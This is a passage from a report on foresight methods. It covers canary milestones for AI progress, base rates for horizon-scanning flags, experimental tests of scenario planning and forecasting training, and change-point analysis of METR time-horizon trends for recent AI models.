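These findings come largely from interviews and observation, which show how useful people found the output but not how many of the signals later mattered. They are also a poor guide to the models of late 2026. But they fit a worry that also applies to newer systems. Because a model learns from what many people have written, when asked for surprising developments it may well offer ones that many people have already found surprising.

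Yuan (2026), in *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, argues that current systems handle explicit knowledge well but lack experts' tacit sense that something is starting to go wrong. This is a vision paper and does not test the claim. The argument is probably strongest for signals that nobody writes down, such as a change of mood in a laboratory. It is weaker for AI research, where much of the early evidence is in papers, code and job advertisements.

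A buyer of such a tool would want to know how many important signals it catches and how often it raises a false alarm. Both are hard to measure on past events, because the training data of a model trained on text from 2026 already show which oddities of 2022 mattered. A fair back-test needs a model whose training data end before the test period begins.

### Canaries

All three of these approaches start with many items and then try to sort them. In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone instead proposed choosing in advance a few things to watch. They take the name from the birds that warned coal miners of bad air, and credit the computer scientist Oren Etzioni with stressing the need for such warnings in AI. They assume that capabilities tend to arrive in sequence, so that some unlock many others.

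Cremer and Whittlestone begin by choosing a particular event, in their case high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that performs at the level of an average adult on the key cognitive measures required for economically relevant tasks. Experts then name milestones on the way to it. Cremer and Whittlestone advise against asking for these directly, because nobody is trained to answer that question. They suggest asking machine learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, and psychologists about which human abilities they find lacking in machines.

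Cremer and Whittlestone interviewed 25 people. Nine worked in machine learning and five were computer scientists specialising in AI. The others were three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, and one person each from animal cognition, neuroscience, neuro-informatics and engineering. One of the opening questions was what deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, would never be able to do. Cremer and Whittlestone turned each limitation into a milestone, an ability that AI had yet to achieve. The resulting 34 milestones range from grammar and common sense to causal reasoning and conscious perception.

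In the next step, experts draw a causal map of the milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes progress on B more likely. In the full method, mixed groups of experts get some training, draw maps together and merge them through discussion and votes. In this first trial, Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map themselves, and they stress that it is only one of many possible maps. Its arrows do not show how strong each effect is. In one chain, forming abstract concepts helps a system reason about things it cannot observe, which helps it reason about causes.

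The canaries are the milestones with the most outgoing arrows. There were two in the 2020 paper:

- **Symbol-like representations**, the ability to break an input into separate abstract parts and reuse them. Cremer and Whittlestone thought that this underpinned grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory, among others.
- **Flexible memory**, the ability to store, recognise and reuse knowledge. It has arrows to five other milestones, which are continual learning, learning from changing data, reinterpreting old data, reasoning by analogy and coping with environments where rewards are rare and late.

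*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024; first published in 2021) adds a third, the ability to posit things that are not visible in a scene, such as another person's intentions. It also allows a milestone with few arrows to count if it is a bottleneck, the only way to some very important later step.

The method has an advantage over open-ended scanning, because anyone can check afterwards whether the named milestones came first. (The comparison of methods later on covers whether they gave useful warning.) But the choice of canaries is less solid than it looks on the map. Cremer and Whittlestone kept each expert's own wording, and note that some milestones may be the same one under two names. Continual learning and learning from changing data, for example, have almost the same definition. If they are one milestone, flexible memory has one fewer arrow, so the ranking depends partly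 on how finely the experts divided the milestones.

"Flexible memory" is also hard to recognise when it arrives. A chatbot that keeps notes between conversations stores and reuses knowledge, but this may not be what the experts meant. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest developing benchmarks for the canaries. Without them, two observers could argue for years about whether a capability has been achieved.

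The assumption about sequence could also fail if one general training method improves many abilities at once, because no single ability would have to come first. The time between a canary and what follows may also be too short for anyone to act. Cremer and Whittlestone accept that reaching a canary could lead to very rapid progress on the later milestones, and want future maps to include estimates of timing. They also warn that researchers can use a good map of bottlenecks to choose what to work on, which could speed up the progress the map was meant to warn of.

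### A thousand candidates, ten that matter

Suppose the agency has collected 1,000 candidate signals, of which 10 will turn out to matter. Its scanner, a person or a machine, flags 80% of the ones that matter and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. This produces 8 correct flags and 99 false alarms, so only 8 of 107 flags, or about 7%, are right.

A signal that matters is eight times as likely to be flagged as one that doesn't (80% against 10%, a likelihood ratio of 8), so a flag raises the odds that a signal matters from 1 to 99 to 8 to 99. The flag is good evidence, but the starting odds are so low that a flagged signal is still very likely to be noise.

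The agency can improve on 7% in several ways. All the rates in this table are invented, and the counts include fractions because they are averages.

| Change | Correct flags | False alarms | Share correct | Signals missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 99 | 7% | 2 |
| Stricter standard, which catches 50% and wrongly flags 2% | 5 | 19.8 | 20% | 5 |
| Second, independent scanner has to agree | 6.4 | 9.9 | 39% | 3.6 |
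| Wait a year and keep only signals that have grown | 7.2 | 24.8 | 23% | 2.8 |
| Search only 200 candidates, including 6 that matter | 4.8 | 19.4 | 20% | 5.2 |

A stricter standard for accepting signals is the easiest change to make, but it misses half of the signals that matter. It is also likely to miss the more useful half, because signals that fit people's existing beliefs will pass most easily.

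The second scanner gives the best result here. The calculation assumes that the two scanners make their mistakes independently, but colleagues who share a mentality filter do not. If the second scanner repeated half of the first one's false alarms, 49.5 false alarms would remain and only about 11% of flags would be correct. Running the same language model twice is an extreme case of shared mistakes. An agency would do better to pair a machine with a person, or an engineer with an economist.

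Waiting helps separate signals from noise if noise fades and real changes grow. The row in the table assumes that after a year 90% of the signals that matter are still growing, compared with 25% of the others. But waiting uses up a year of warning. If the event comes three years after the first signal and the agency needs two years to prepare, it has time to wait once. If the event comes after two years, waiting makes the flag more accurate but leaves the agency only one year to prepare, which is too little.

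Narrowing the search raises the starting odds in this example from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100, but it also excludes four of the ten signals that matter, and the agency will never find out that it missed them. Narrowing is a deliberate version of the surveillance filter. The canary method narrows the search much further, by watching only two or three of 34 milestones.

Whether 7% is too low depends on what the agency does with a flag. At that rate it has to follow up about 13 flags to find one that matters, which is worthwhile if catching a real signal is worth more than 13 times the cost of following up a flag. An afternoon of reading per flag easily meets that condition, but building a new testing centre almost certainly doesn't. Ansoff's advice to match the response to the state of knowledge makes most sense as a comparison of this kind. Cremer and Whittlestone take a similar view of canaries.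 They would set a low threshold because they think overspending slightly on monitoring is better than missing a large change, though they admit that a wrong canary can also distract people from more important things.

The calculation doesn't account for how false alarms wear out the patience of the people who receive them. If the agency follows up ten of its 107 flags at random, there is about a 44% chance that none is a real signal. An official who has read ten worthless reports may not open the eleventh. Arnold pointed out that a permanent sense of crisis eventually feels normal, and compared it to a driver who concentrates hard for so long that his attention fails. So the agency might reasonably choose the second scanner, even though it misses 1.6 more real signals on average, because the official is more likely to read a list on which two in five flags are real.

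In practice no agency knows that 10 of its 1,000 candidates matter, or what its error rates are. It could estimate both by keeping a list of every candidate, including those it rejected, and checking the whole list some years later. If it keeps only the candidates it flagged, it can count its false alarms but not its misses.

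## Do scenario exercises and horizon scans improve foresight when they are tested?

An agency that keeps its rejected candidates can work out how good its scanning is, but only after years. Psychologists have found quicker ways to test scenarios, mostly on students, volunteers and experts outside AI. Tests of horizon scanning are rarer, and most look back at what became of the items on a published list.

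*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes coherent judgements, which obey the rules of logic and probability, from correspondent ones, which agree with the facts. Giving a fair coin a 90% chance of heads and a 10% chance of tails is coherent but wrong. If someone gives heads 50% and tails 60%, the judgement is incoherent because the probabilities add up to more than 100%, so at least one of them must be wrong. Researchers can test coherence without waiting for the event.

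### Confidence before and after

People are often too sure of their forecasts, and advocates of scenario planning hope that imagining several futures will correct this. Schoemaker tested the idea in *Multiple scenario development* (1993), which reports two experiments on confidence ranges and two on coherence. In the range experiments, MBA students chose a strategic issue and forecast quantities such as a profit margin or a market share. They gave a best guess and a range that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value, both before and after working with scenarios. Their ranges were wider afterward, which suggests that they had become less confident.

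Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found in 1996 that scenarios made people more confident, the opposite of Schoemaker's result. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast figures such as the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population over five decades. Students who used one or more scenarios became more confident than a control group. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the conflict: Schoemaker had no control group, and his students knew more about what they were forecasting. People might widen a range simply because they are asked for it a second time, and a control group would help show whether they do.

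A wider range also isn't necessarily better. Ranges given with 90% confidence should miss the true value one time in ten, so students should widen theirs only if they miss more often than that, such as half the time. Schoemaker thought scenarios work by setting one bias against another. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. A vivid account of a price war, for example, can make low profits seem more likely than they are, which offsets some overconfidence. But the result will be about right only if the two biases are similar in size.

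Phadnis and colleagues ran three field experiments with people who plan or use American freight transport, including company heads and government planners. These experts judged real proposals for roads, ports and railways over a 30-year horizon. They answered a questionnaire before seeing any scenario, spent part of a day discussing one scenario, and then heard how groups that discussed other scenarios had judged the same investments.

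In scenario workshops at an ocean port, experts changed 198 of 285 judgements between the first questionnaire and the last, but their average confidence barely changed, from 81.1% to 81.4%. Experts at a state transport department changed 189 of 343, also with no clear overall shift in confidence. So scenarios may change what people recommend without making them more or less sure of it. But the workshops had no control group, because they had to give the host agencies usable advice. Some experts would probably have changed their answers anyway.

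The researchers had randomly assigned experts to scenarios within each type of organisation, which makes the effect of a single scenario easier to see. When experts changed their judgement of an investment that their group considered useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were in favour of the investment. When the group considered the investment wasteful, 69% of the changes were against it. An expert's advice therefore depended partly on the scenario they were assigned. This effect is hard to interpret, though, because the experts had just voted on which investments were useful and may have wanted to be consistent.

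The third workshop offers the best evidence for the claim that scenarios make plans more robust. At a federal agency, 27 experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The share of choices that went to the least flexible strategy, building specific projects, fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% after it, while the share for a more flexible strategy rose from 12% to 23%. The statistical test treated the 351 pairs of answers as independent, although only 27 people gave them, so it probably overstates how certain the result is. The questionnaire also pointed out which strategies were flexible, so after a day spent on uncertain futures, the experts may have guessed which answer the organisers hoped for.

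Nobody yet knows whether the flexible choices were better. A region that badly needs a bridge, for example, may be worse off for keeping its options open.

### The wording of extremes

Derbyshire and colleagues tested how the wording of a request affects the extreme outcomes people choose. They recruited 264 people with degrees through a website and showed them diagrams of the causes behind two quantities, monthly COVID-19 deaths in England and the median British house price. Each diagram came with the figure for August 2021 (2,989 deaths or £264,244). Participants then gave a high and a low value for a date six or twelve months later. The researchers asked some participants for "surprising" values, some for "plausible" values and some for "probable" values.

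| Wording | Average gap between high and low, deaths | Average gap, house price |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising | about 25,000 | about £193,000 |
| Plausible | about 7,400 | about £91,000 |
| Probable | about 5,100 | about £76,000 |

The figures average the results for a simple and a complex version of each diagram. Complexity made no significant difference.

Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that people treat "plausible" much like "probable". For deaths, the difference between the two wordings could easily be chance. For house prices, "plausible" produced a wider gap, with a *p*-value of 0.039, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the wording had no effect. But the test was one-sided, so it counted only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, so the evidence on whether people treat the two words differently is weak.

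"Surprising" clearly widened the gap for house prices. The result for deaths is less certain, because a few very large answers account for much of the average. In one group, the mean gap was about 40,000 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was about 124,000.

The experiment measured how extreme the answers were, not whether they improved foresight, so a participant who wrote down ten million deaths would have scored very well. Using the word "surprising" is an easy remedy for a team that never considers extremes, but someone still has to decide which extremes deserve preparation.

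### Chances that add up to 158%

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied political experts' forecasts for about 20 years and published the results in 2005. In that study, he asked experts to explore scenarios for the possible break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. The economist Bryan Caplan describes the exercises in *Mind Wide Open* (first published on Econlib, 2006). Before the Canadian exercise, the probabilities that experts gave the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's total was 158%.

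According to Caplan, the exercises also made the experts less accurate, because they raised the probabilities of events that didn't happen. LeCompte, in an identically titled chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, says more cautiously that limited evidence suggests a loss of accuracy. The finding of incoherence is firmer, because probabilities that add up to 158% must contain errors regardless of what happens to Canada.

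Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big theory to everything, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and doubt their own. Foxes usually forecast better, but scenarios led them further astray than hedgehogs, especially the foxes who specialised in the topic. Taking odd possibilities seriously normally helps foxes, but a scenario workshop presents a great many at once. When Tetlock confronted experts with their logical errors, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes tended to move towards the relative probabilities they had developed during the exercise.

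Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had published an explanation for totals like this in 1994. Their support theory starts from the idea that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description gets some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If *A* and *B* are the only possibilities under consideration, the judged probability of *A* is

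P(*A* rather than *B*) = s(*A*) / (s(*A*) + s(*B*))

where s stands for support. "Canada breaks up" is a vague description. If someone unpacks it into "Quebec leaves and the rest holds together" and "Quebec leaves and Alberta follows", each part brings its own reasons to mind. The parts together then usually get more support than the original phrase.

Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an expert who thinks about any one of them in detail gives it a support of 10. She would give the other three a combined support of 30 if she considered each separately, but she gives them only 15 when she treats them as a vague alternative. She therefore puts the chance of the first outcome at 10/(10 + 15), or 40%. If she judges all four outcomes this way, her probabilities add up to 160%. These numbers are invented, but they show that an expert can reach a total close to 158% without doing anything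 very strange.

Dividing every probability by the total makes them add up to 100% but doesn't remove the bias. Suppose experts give Canadian unity a 60% chance and break-up 40%. A workshop then describes three ways of breaking up, and the experts give each of them 20%, while unity stays at 60%. The total is now 120%. Dividing by 1.2 gives unity and break-up a 50% chance each, even though the experts have no new evidence about either. Scenario writers who describe more ways for things to change than to stay the same will tend to make change seem more likely. LeCompte reports that this happened, and that extra detail made the effect worse.

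Planners can add an "other" category for futures they haven't thought of, but support theory also predicts that people will likely underestimate its probability because the description is so vague.

Two topics are a small sample for judging accuracy. Canada stayed together, so any procedure that made a break-up seem more likely was bound to score badly, though it would have looked accurate if Quebec had left. But the result wasn't only bad luck. Tetlock found across his wider study that experts overestimate the probability of change, so a method that raises their estimates further needs some safeguard.

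Tetlock also found that scenarios can reduce hindsight bias. People who know how something turned out tend to misremember what they predicted. When experts imagined how events could have gone differently, they remembered their original forecasts more accurately, though still imperfectly. This could help people judge old warnings fairly, but the probabilities the experts gave to the imagined histories again added up to well over 100%.

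### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

The strongest test of scenario thinking comes from a tournament that IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence services, began in 2011. Five university groups competed to forecast political events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments of one group, the Good Judgment Project, which included Tetlock.

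In the first year, researchers randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Some forecasters worked alone, some could see the distribution of others' forecasts, and some worked in teams. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. Probability training taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates, and watch for common errors. It also taught them to extrapolate over time when a variable was continuous, so the experiment partly compared scenarios with trend lines.

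The researchers scored forecasts on 85 questions from that year, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. They used the Brier score, a squared-error penalty that here runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a certain but wrong one. False alarms and misses both worsen the score, but it doesn't show how many of each there were.

Both kinds of training improved accuracy. Scenario training beat no training, and probability training beat scenario training by a smaller margin (*p* = 0.026). Among people who worked alone, the average scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month were:

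| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Scenario training seems to have helped most in the first week a question was open. In the middle of the question's life, probability training still helped, but scenario training made no visible difference. The pattern was similar for teams: scenario training improved the score from 0.42 to 0.36 in the first week but left it at 0.33 in the middle. These differences are small and could be partly chance, but it would make sense if considering more possibilities helped most when people had little information.

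*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) later analysed the same year and found nearly equal gains, with scenario training improving scores by 11% and probability training by 10% compared with no training. The analysis included only the 384 people in the three groups who had attempted more than 30 questions. This may have excluded people who weren't trying, but it weakens the random comparison if the courses affected who kept going. The fuller sample is therefore the better guide to which training worked best, although both analyses found that scenario training was better than no training.

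This result is compatible with Tetlock's 158%. The tournament's scenario training included the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes must add up to 100%, and a warning against predicting too much change. Both guard against the errors Tetlock had found, and a planning workshop that sets probabilities aside offers neither. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the 11% came from imagining futures and how much from the arithmetic.

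We can't separate the effects of the two courses in later years either, because Chang and colleagues combined them from the second year. The combined training improved scores by 12% that year, and later versions improved them by 6% and 7%. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principle they had used in an explanation. Those who cited comparison classes, meaning how often similar events had happened before, made more accurate forecasts. Citing "wildcards, accidents, and black swans" had no detectable relation to accuracy. People chose the principles themselves and may have thought of wildcards mainly on hard questions, so this is weak evidence against looking for surprises.

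The larger limitation is time, since the questions in the first two years stayed open for an average of 102 days. The organisers also wrote all of these questions, so forecasters judged whether a named event would happen by a given date without having to notice that the event was worth asking about.

### A scan after ten years

Horizon scanning is meant to identify what to ask about, and conservation has one of the few records long enough to check. In 2009 a group led by the zoologist William Sutherland picked 15 little-known developments that could affect biodiversity, and it has produced a similar list every year since. Sutherland and colleagues reviewed the first list in 2019. They judged that five topics, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had produced widespread effects, six moderate effects and one a low effect, and that three had not emerged.

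If only widespread effects count, the conservation scientists were right about five of 15 topics, or 33%. If moderate effects count too, they were right about 11, or 73%. Both figures are far above the 7% in the invented example of an agency with 1,000 candidates, but the scientists had published only their favourite topics.

The scan had no comparison list, so the 73% might reflect the scanners' skill or just how often topics that experts are already discussing go on to have some effect. Marine scientists, for example, had been writing about microplastics since at least 2004, so the scan drew attention to a known problem more than it discovered one. Comparing the chosen topics with those the group considered and rejected would show whether its selection added anything. Comparing them with 15 topics from a simpler exercise, such as a survey of journal editors, would show whether the more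 elaborate process helped.

Reviewers who start with the 15 topics can count false alarms but not misses. To count misses, someone who hasn't seen the list would have to write down the developments that mattered most to biodiversity in the following decade, and then check how many were missing from the list. Independent judges would also help with the rest of the review, since Sutherland led both the scan and the assessment of how it turned out.

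The review also found that 12 conservation organisations had become more aware of most of the topics since 2009. Raising awareness is closer to the purpose of a scan. But awareness of a growing problem tends to rise anyway, and the review had no comparison group of similar organisations that had never seen the list, so the scan may not have caused the increase.

Text mining should be easier to back-test, because researchers can control which documents a program is given. But the back-test needs a baseline too. Suppose a program flags 50 terms and 30 of them become much more common over the next five years. If a simple list of last year's 50 fastest-growing terms gets 25 right, the program has added only five. This test also measures how well a program predicts what people will write about, which is an imperfect measure of importance because a fashionable word can spread through the literature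 without much changing in the world.

Other researchers have looked for benefits in companies' financial results. Phadnis and colleagues cite a 2001 field study by Robert Phelps and others that associated scenario planning with faster growth and higher profitability, but they point out that stronger firms may be more likely to do scenario planning. In 2018, René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum partly addressed this problem by measuring foresight first. They compared the foresight practices of several dozen large European firms in 2008 with how much foresight each firm needed, then looked at the firms' performance in 2015. The best-prepared firms were 33% more profitable than the average, and their market value had grown by 200% more.

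The foresight in 2008 came before the success in 2015, so the success is less likely to have caused it. But nobody assigned firms to foresight at random, and a well-managed firm may both scan carefully and make money for other reasons. A 200% advantage seems too large for scanning alone to explain. Neither study counted how many changes the firms foresaw or missed.

### Whether to keep score

Many scenario planners would say that most of these tests measure the wrong thing, because scenarios are meant to change how managers think. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, explain why such a change might matter. Managers whose strategy has worked for years come to see the world in terms of that strategy and keep to it after conditions change. A forecast based on the same view will not help them much, but a scenario might, even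 if it never comes true.

Some scholars go further and object to experiments altogether. Henry Mintzberg argued in 1977 that a laboratory removes the complexity that determines how organisations behave. Derbyshire and colleagues accept that causes interact and new ones appear, but they still want more experiments. They cite earlier studies that counted 23 distinct ways of creating scenarios and noted that few had been tested. To address the complexity problem, they rely on conceptual replication, in which researchers test the same idea in a new setting instead of repeating one procedure exactly. If scenarios made plans more flexible among port managers, hospital directors and army officers, it would be hard to attribute the result to one artificial setting.

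Changing how people think is a reasonable aim for scenarios, but achieving it isn't enough to show that they help. The experts in the freight workshops changed over half of their judgements, but a persuasive exercise with no factual basis might have had the same effect. Scenario planners need to specify which change would count as an improvement and test for it. For instance, they could test whether managers who have used scenarios notice sooner than other managers when a plan has stopped working. Asking participants whether they decided better is a weaker test, because people who have just put effort into an exercise have a reason to think well of it. This weakness applies to an experiment by Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf, which found that scenarios improved students' self-reported decision quality.

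Phadnis and colleagues object on more practical grounds that a decision's outcome depends on many things besides the process that produced it, so a good result doesn't show that the process was good. Luck would average out over enough decisions. But if scenarios raised the share of decisions that turn out well from 50% to 60%, which would be a large benefit, a randomised trial would need nearly 400 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Such a trial is unlikely for national AI strategies but might be feasible for something like local flood plans.

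Long time horizons are less of an obstacle to forecasting than they seem. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored expert judgements made five, ten and 25 years ahead. Accuracy fell faster on topics where expertise had given no advantage in shorter-range forecasts. They also propose that rival schools agree in advance on bets about the questions that divide them. This would suit the dispute over foresight methods fairly well, since the two sides often can't agree afterwards on what a result means.

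Horizon scanners have a different defence, that a successful warning can prevent what it warns about. If a scan identifies a dangerous chemical and governments ban it, a reviewer ten years later may record a topic that never emerged. The reviewer can check for this by looking for the ban. For each of the three topics in the conservation scan that had not emerged, somebody would have to show that people acted and that the action could plausibly have made the difference. Otherwise a scanner could claim every false alarm as a success. A scan can also help bring about what it predicts, for example if investors read that synthetic meat is promising and put money into it.

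Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes an approach that combines scenarios with forecasts that can be scored. It starts with several scenarios and then assigns probabilities to events that could occur along the way. Planners could keep their scenarios and still be scored on how accurately they forecast the events. The approach would also need the tournament's safeguards, because Tetlock's experts went wrong when they turned stories into probabilities.

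### How far the results can be compared

| Test | Comparison | What it measured | Misses and false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoemaker | Same students before and after | Width of ranges | Not counted |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | Control group | Confidence | Not counted |
| Phadnis and colleagues | Same experts before and after | Recommendations and confidence | Not counted |
| Derbyshire and colleagues | Groups with different wording | Extremity of estimates | Not counted |
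| Tetlock's scenario exercises | Same experts before and after | Coherence and accuracy | Both affect accuracy |
| Mellers and colleagues; Chang and colleagues | Random groups, one untrained | Accuracy | Both affect the score |
| Conservation scan | None | Later effects, as judged by reviewers | False alarms only |
| Studies of firms | Other firms, not assigned at random | Growth and profit | Not counted |

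The evidence on scenarios is better, but only for a limited use. A short course that combines scenarios with the rules of probability probably makes people's forecasts over a few months somewhat more accurate. Extra training in comparison classes and averages seems to work at least as well. Exploring vivid futures without the rules of probability can lead people to give probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. Few studies have tested whether scenarios lead organisations to prepare better for events decades away.

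There is no comparable experiment for scanning. The conservation record shows that a group of specialists can produce a list on which most topics go on to matter at least moderately, but not that scanning finds more than informed people would have noticed without it. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* treats scanning and scenarios as one activity, in which people look for signals and then build scenarios from them. Many organisations work this way, so even if a study of firms found a clear benefit, we might not know which part had helped.

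These results don't show which method is better, because people in the two kinds of test had different tasks. The 11% better Brier score measures how well people answered questions that somebody else had chosen, whereas the list on which 11 of 15 topics mattered reflects how well people chose the questions, and it included no probabilities to score. To compare the methods directly, researchers would have to randomly assign teams to write scenarios, scan for signals or use neither method, and give them all the same subject and amount of time. Every team would submit the same number of possible developments, with a probability for each, and judges who didn't know which method each team had used would score them years later. To count what every team had missed, the judges would also need a list of the important developments from someone who had seen none of the entries.

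## How can a smooth trend be told from a bend or a break?

A trend line's error is easy to measure, unlike that of a scenario or a scan, because each new measurement falls at some distance from the line. That distance is harder to interpret, because a measurement well above the line could be noise, the start of a bend or a break, and for a while all three can look the same.

### Five shapes

In these formulas, *y* is the measure, *t* is time, and the other letters are numbers a forecaster estimates from the data.

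| Shape | Formula | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | log *y* = *a* + *bt* | 2 |
| Exponential with a change of slope at time *c* | log *y* = *a* + *bt* before *c*, and *a* + *bt* + *k*(*t* − *c*) after | 4 |
| Exponential with a jump at time *c* | log *y* = *a* + *bt* before *c*, and *a* + *bt* + *j* after | 4 |
| Faster than exponential | *y* = *A* / (*T* − *t*)^*q* | 3 |
| Logistic | *y* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*))) | 3 |

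The second shape is a bend and the third is a break. In the fourth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. *y* would become infinite at time *T*, so the formula has to fail before then. The logistic curve levels off at a ceiling, *L*, and reaches half of that value at time *m*.

The shapes can look very similar, as an example with invented numbers shows. The exponential measure starts at 10 and doubles every six months. The bend shortens the doubling time to four months after year 2, and the break multiplies the measure by four just after year 2. In the faster-than-exponential case, the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

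| Shape | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10 | 40 | 160 | 640 | 2,560 |
| Bend | 10 | 40 | 160 | 1,280 | 10,240 |
| Break | 10 | 40 | 160 | 2,560 | 10,240 |
| Faster than exponential | 10 | 34 | 158 | 1,157 | 20,277 |
| Logistic | 10 | 39 | 139 | 393 | 721 |

All five lie between 139 and 160 in year 2, but by year 4 the highest is 28 times the lowest. The bend and the break have the same value in year 4. After the break, the measure stays at four times the old trend, while after the bend the gap doubles every year.

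Long before time *m*, the logistic curve looks exponential because the term e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)) is much larger than 1. The 1 in the formula then hardly matters, so *y* ≈ *L*e^(*r*(*t* − *m*)). The curve falls below that exponential by exactly the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling it is 1% below the exponential, and halfway up it is 50% below. Early data are therefore almost no help in working out where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

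### Choosing a shape from few data

A line that may bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because the forecaster can set the bend to zero. A better fit alone therefore does not show that a trend has bent.

A change-point test checks whether a bent line fits the data better than a straight one by more than chance would produce. The analyst fits one straight line to the logarithms of the data, then fits a bent line for every possible date of the bend and keeps the best one. Next she simulates many series with the same amount of noise but no bend, and repeats the procedure on each. If the bend improves the fit as much as it did for the real data in only one simulated series in 100, it is probably real. She needs the simulations because anyone who searches through enough dates will find a bend in pure noise.

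Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried a simpler test on synthetic data about AI capabilities. Their program estimated the date of a bend and raised an alarm if the slope afterwards was at least twice the slope before. When every new model improved at double the old pace and the noise was moderate, the alarm came within two to three months. But the program also raised an alarm in 38% of the series without a speed-up, and this rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Even if the program caught every real doubling of the pace, an alarm would be only 2.6 times as likely when the pace had doubled as when it hadn't changed, so someone who had given a speed-up a 20% chance should raise that to about 40% after an alarm. Ho and colleagues sensibly recommend the test as a prompt for further investigation, not as proof.

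Forecasters can back-test curves with out-of-sample prediction, fitting each type of curve to the data up to some date and scoring it on the later points. Extra parameters don't automatically improve the score, because the later points weren't used to fit them. The result depends heavily on the cut-off date. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to data up to September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year, but they had deliberately chosen a cut-off just before a new kind of model appeared. A good score also shows only that the trend held during the test period. The invented logistic curve, for example, is still within 15% of the exponential in year 2.

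The forecaster also has to decide how to measure error. METR fits a line to the logarithm of the time horizon, so an estimate that is double the measured value counts the same at four minutes as at four hours. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons by minimising squared errors in minutes. A 10% error on a 320-minute horizon then adds 1,024 to the total, while a 100% error on a 3.5-minute horizon adds only 12, so the newest models determine nearly the whole curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the two fits hard to compare fairly, and say that the data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or a logistic curve.

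### Two slopes from one table

In the time horizons that METR (2026) published in January, GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. That is log₂(60/3.5) = 4.10 doublings in 713 days, or one every 174 days.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, 273 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At the old pace, the horizon would have doubled 1.57 times in that period, from 60 minutes to about 178 (60 × 2^1.57). METR measured 320 minutes. At the old pace, going from 60 to 320 minutes would have taken 420 days, so Claude Opus 4.5 arrived 147 days ahead of the trend. Between the two releases, the horizon doubled every 113 days.

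A change from 174 days to 113 suggests a bend but doesn't establish one, because the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5, which runs from 170 to 729 minutes, just includes the predicted 178. The prediction is also uncertain, because the interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes, and the same calculation predicts 75 minutes from the lower value and 391 from the upper.

This probably overstates the uncertainty somewhat. METR ran the models on the same tasks, so if those tasks are too easy, several horizons will be too high together and their ratios will change little. But this removes only part of the error in the slopes, because GPT-4's horizon depends on tasks that take a few minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's depends on tasks that take several hours. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

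The choice of models is a bigger problem. Every row in this table ends with Claude Opus 4.5.

| First model | Middle model | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 174 days | 113 days |
| The same, on METR's earlier set of tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 211 days | 115 days |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 117 days | 113 days |
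| GPT-4, March 2023 | o3 | 149 days | 158 days |

The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, hardly better than the first version. Starting from the November version removes nearly all of the speed-up. OpenAI's o3 came out on 16 April 2025, only 51 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 121 minutes. Using o3 as the middle model turns the speed-up into a slight slowdown.

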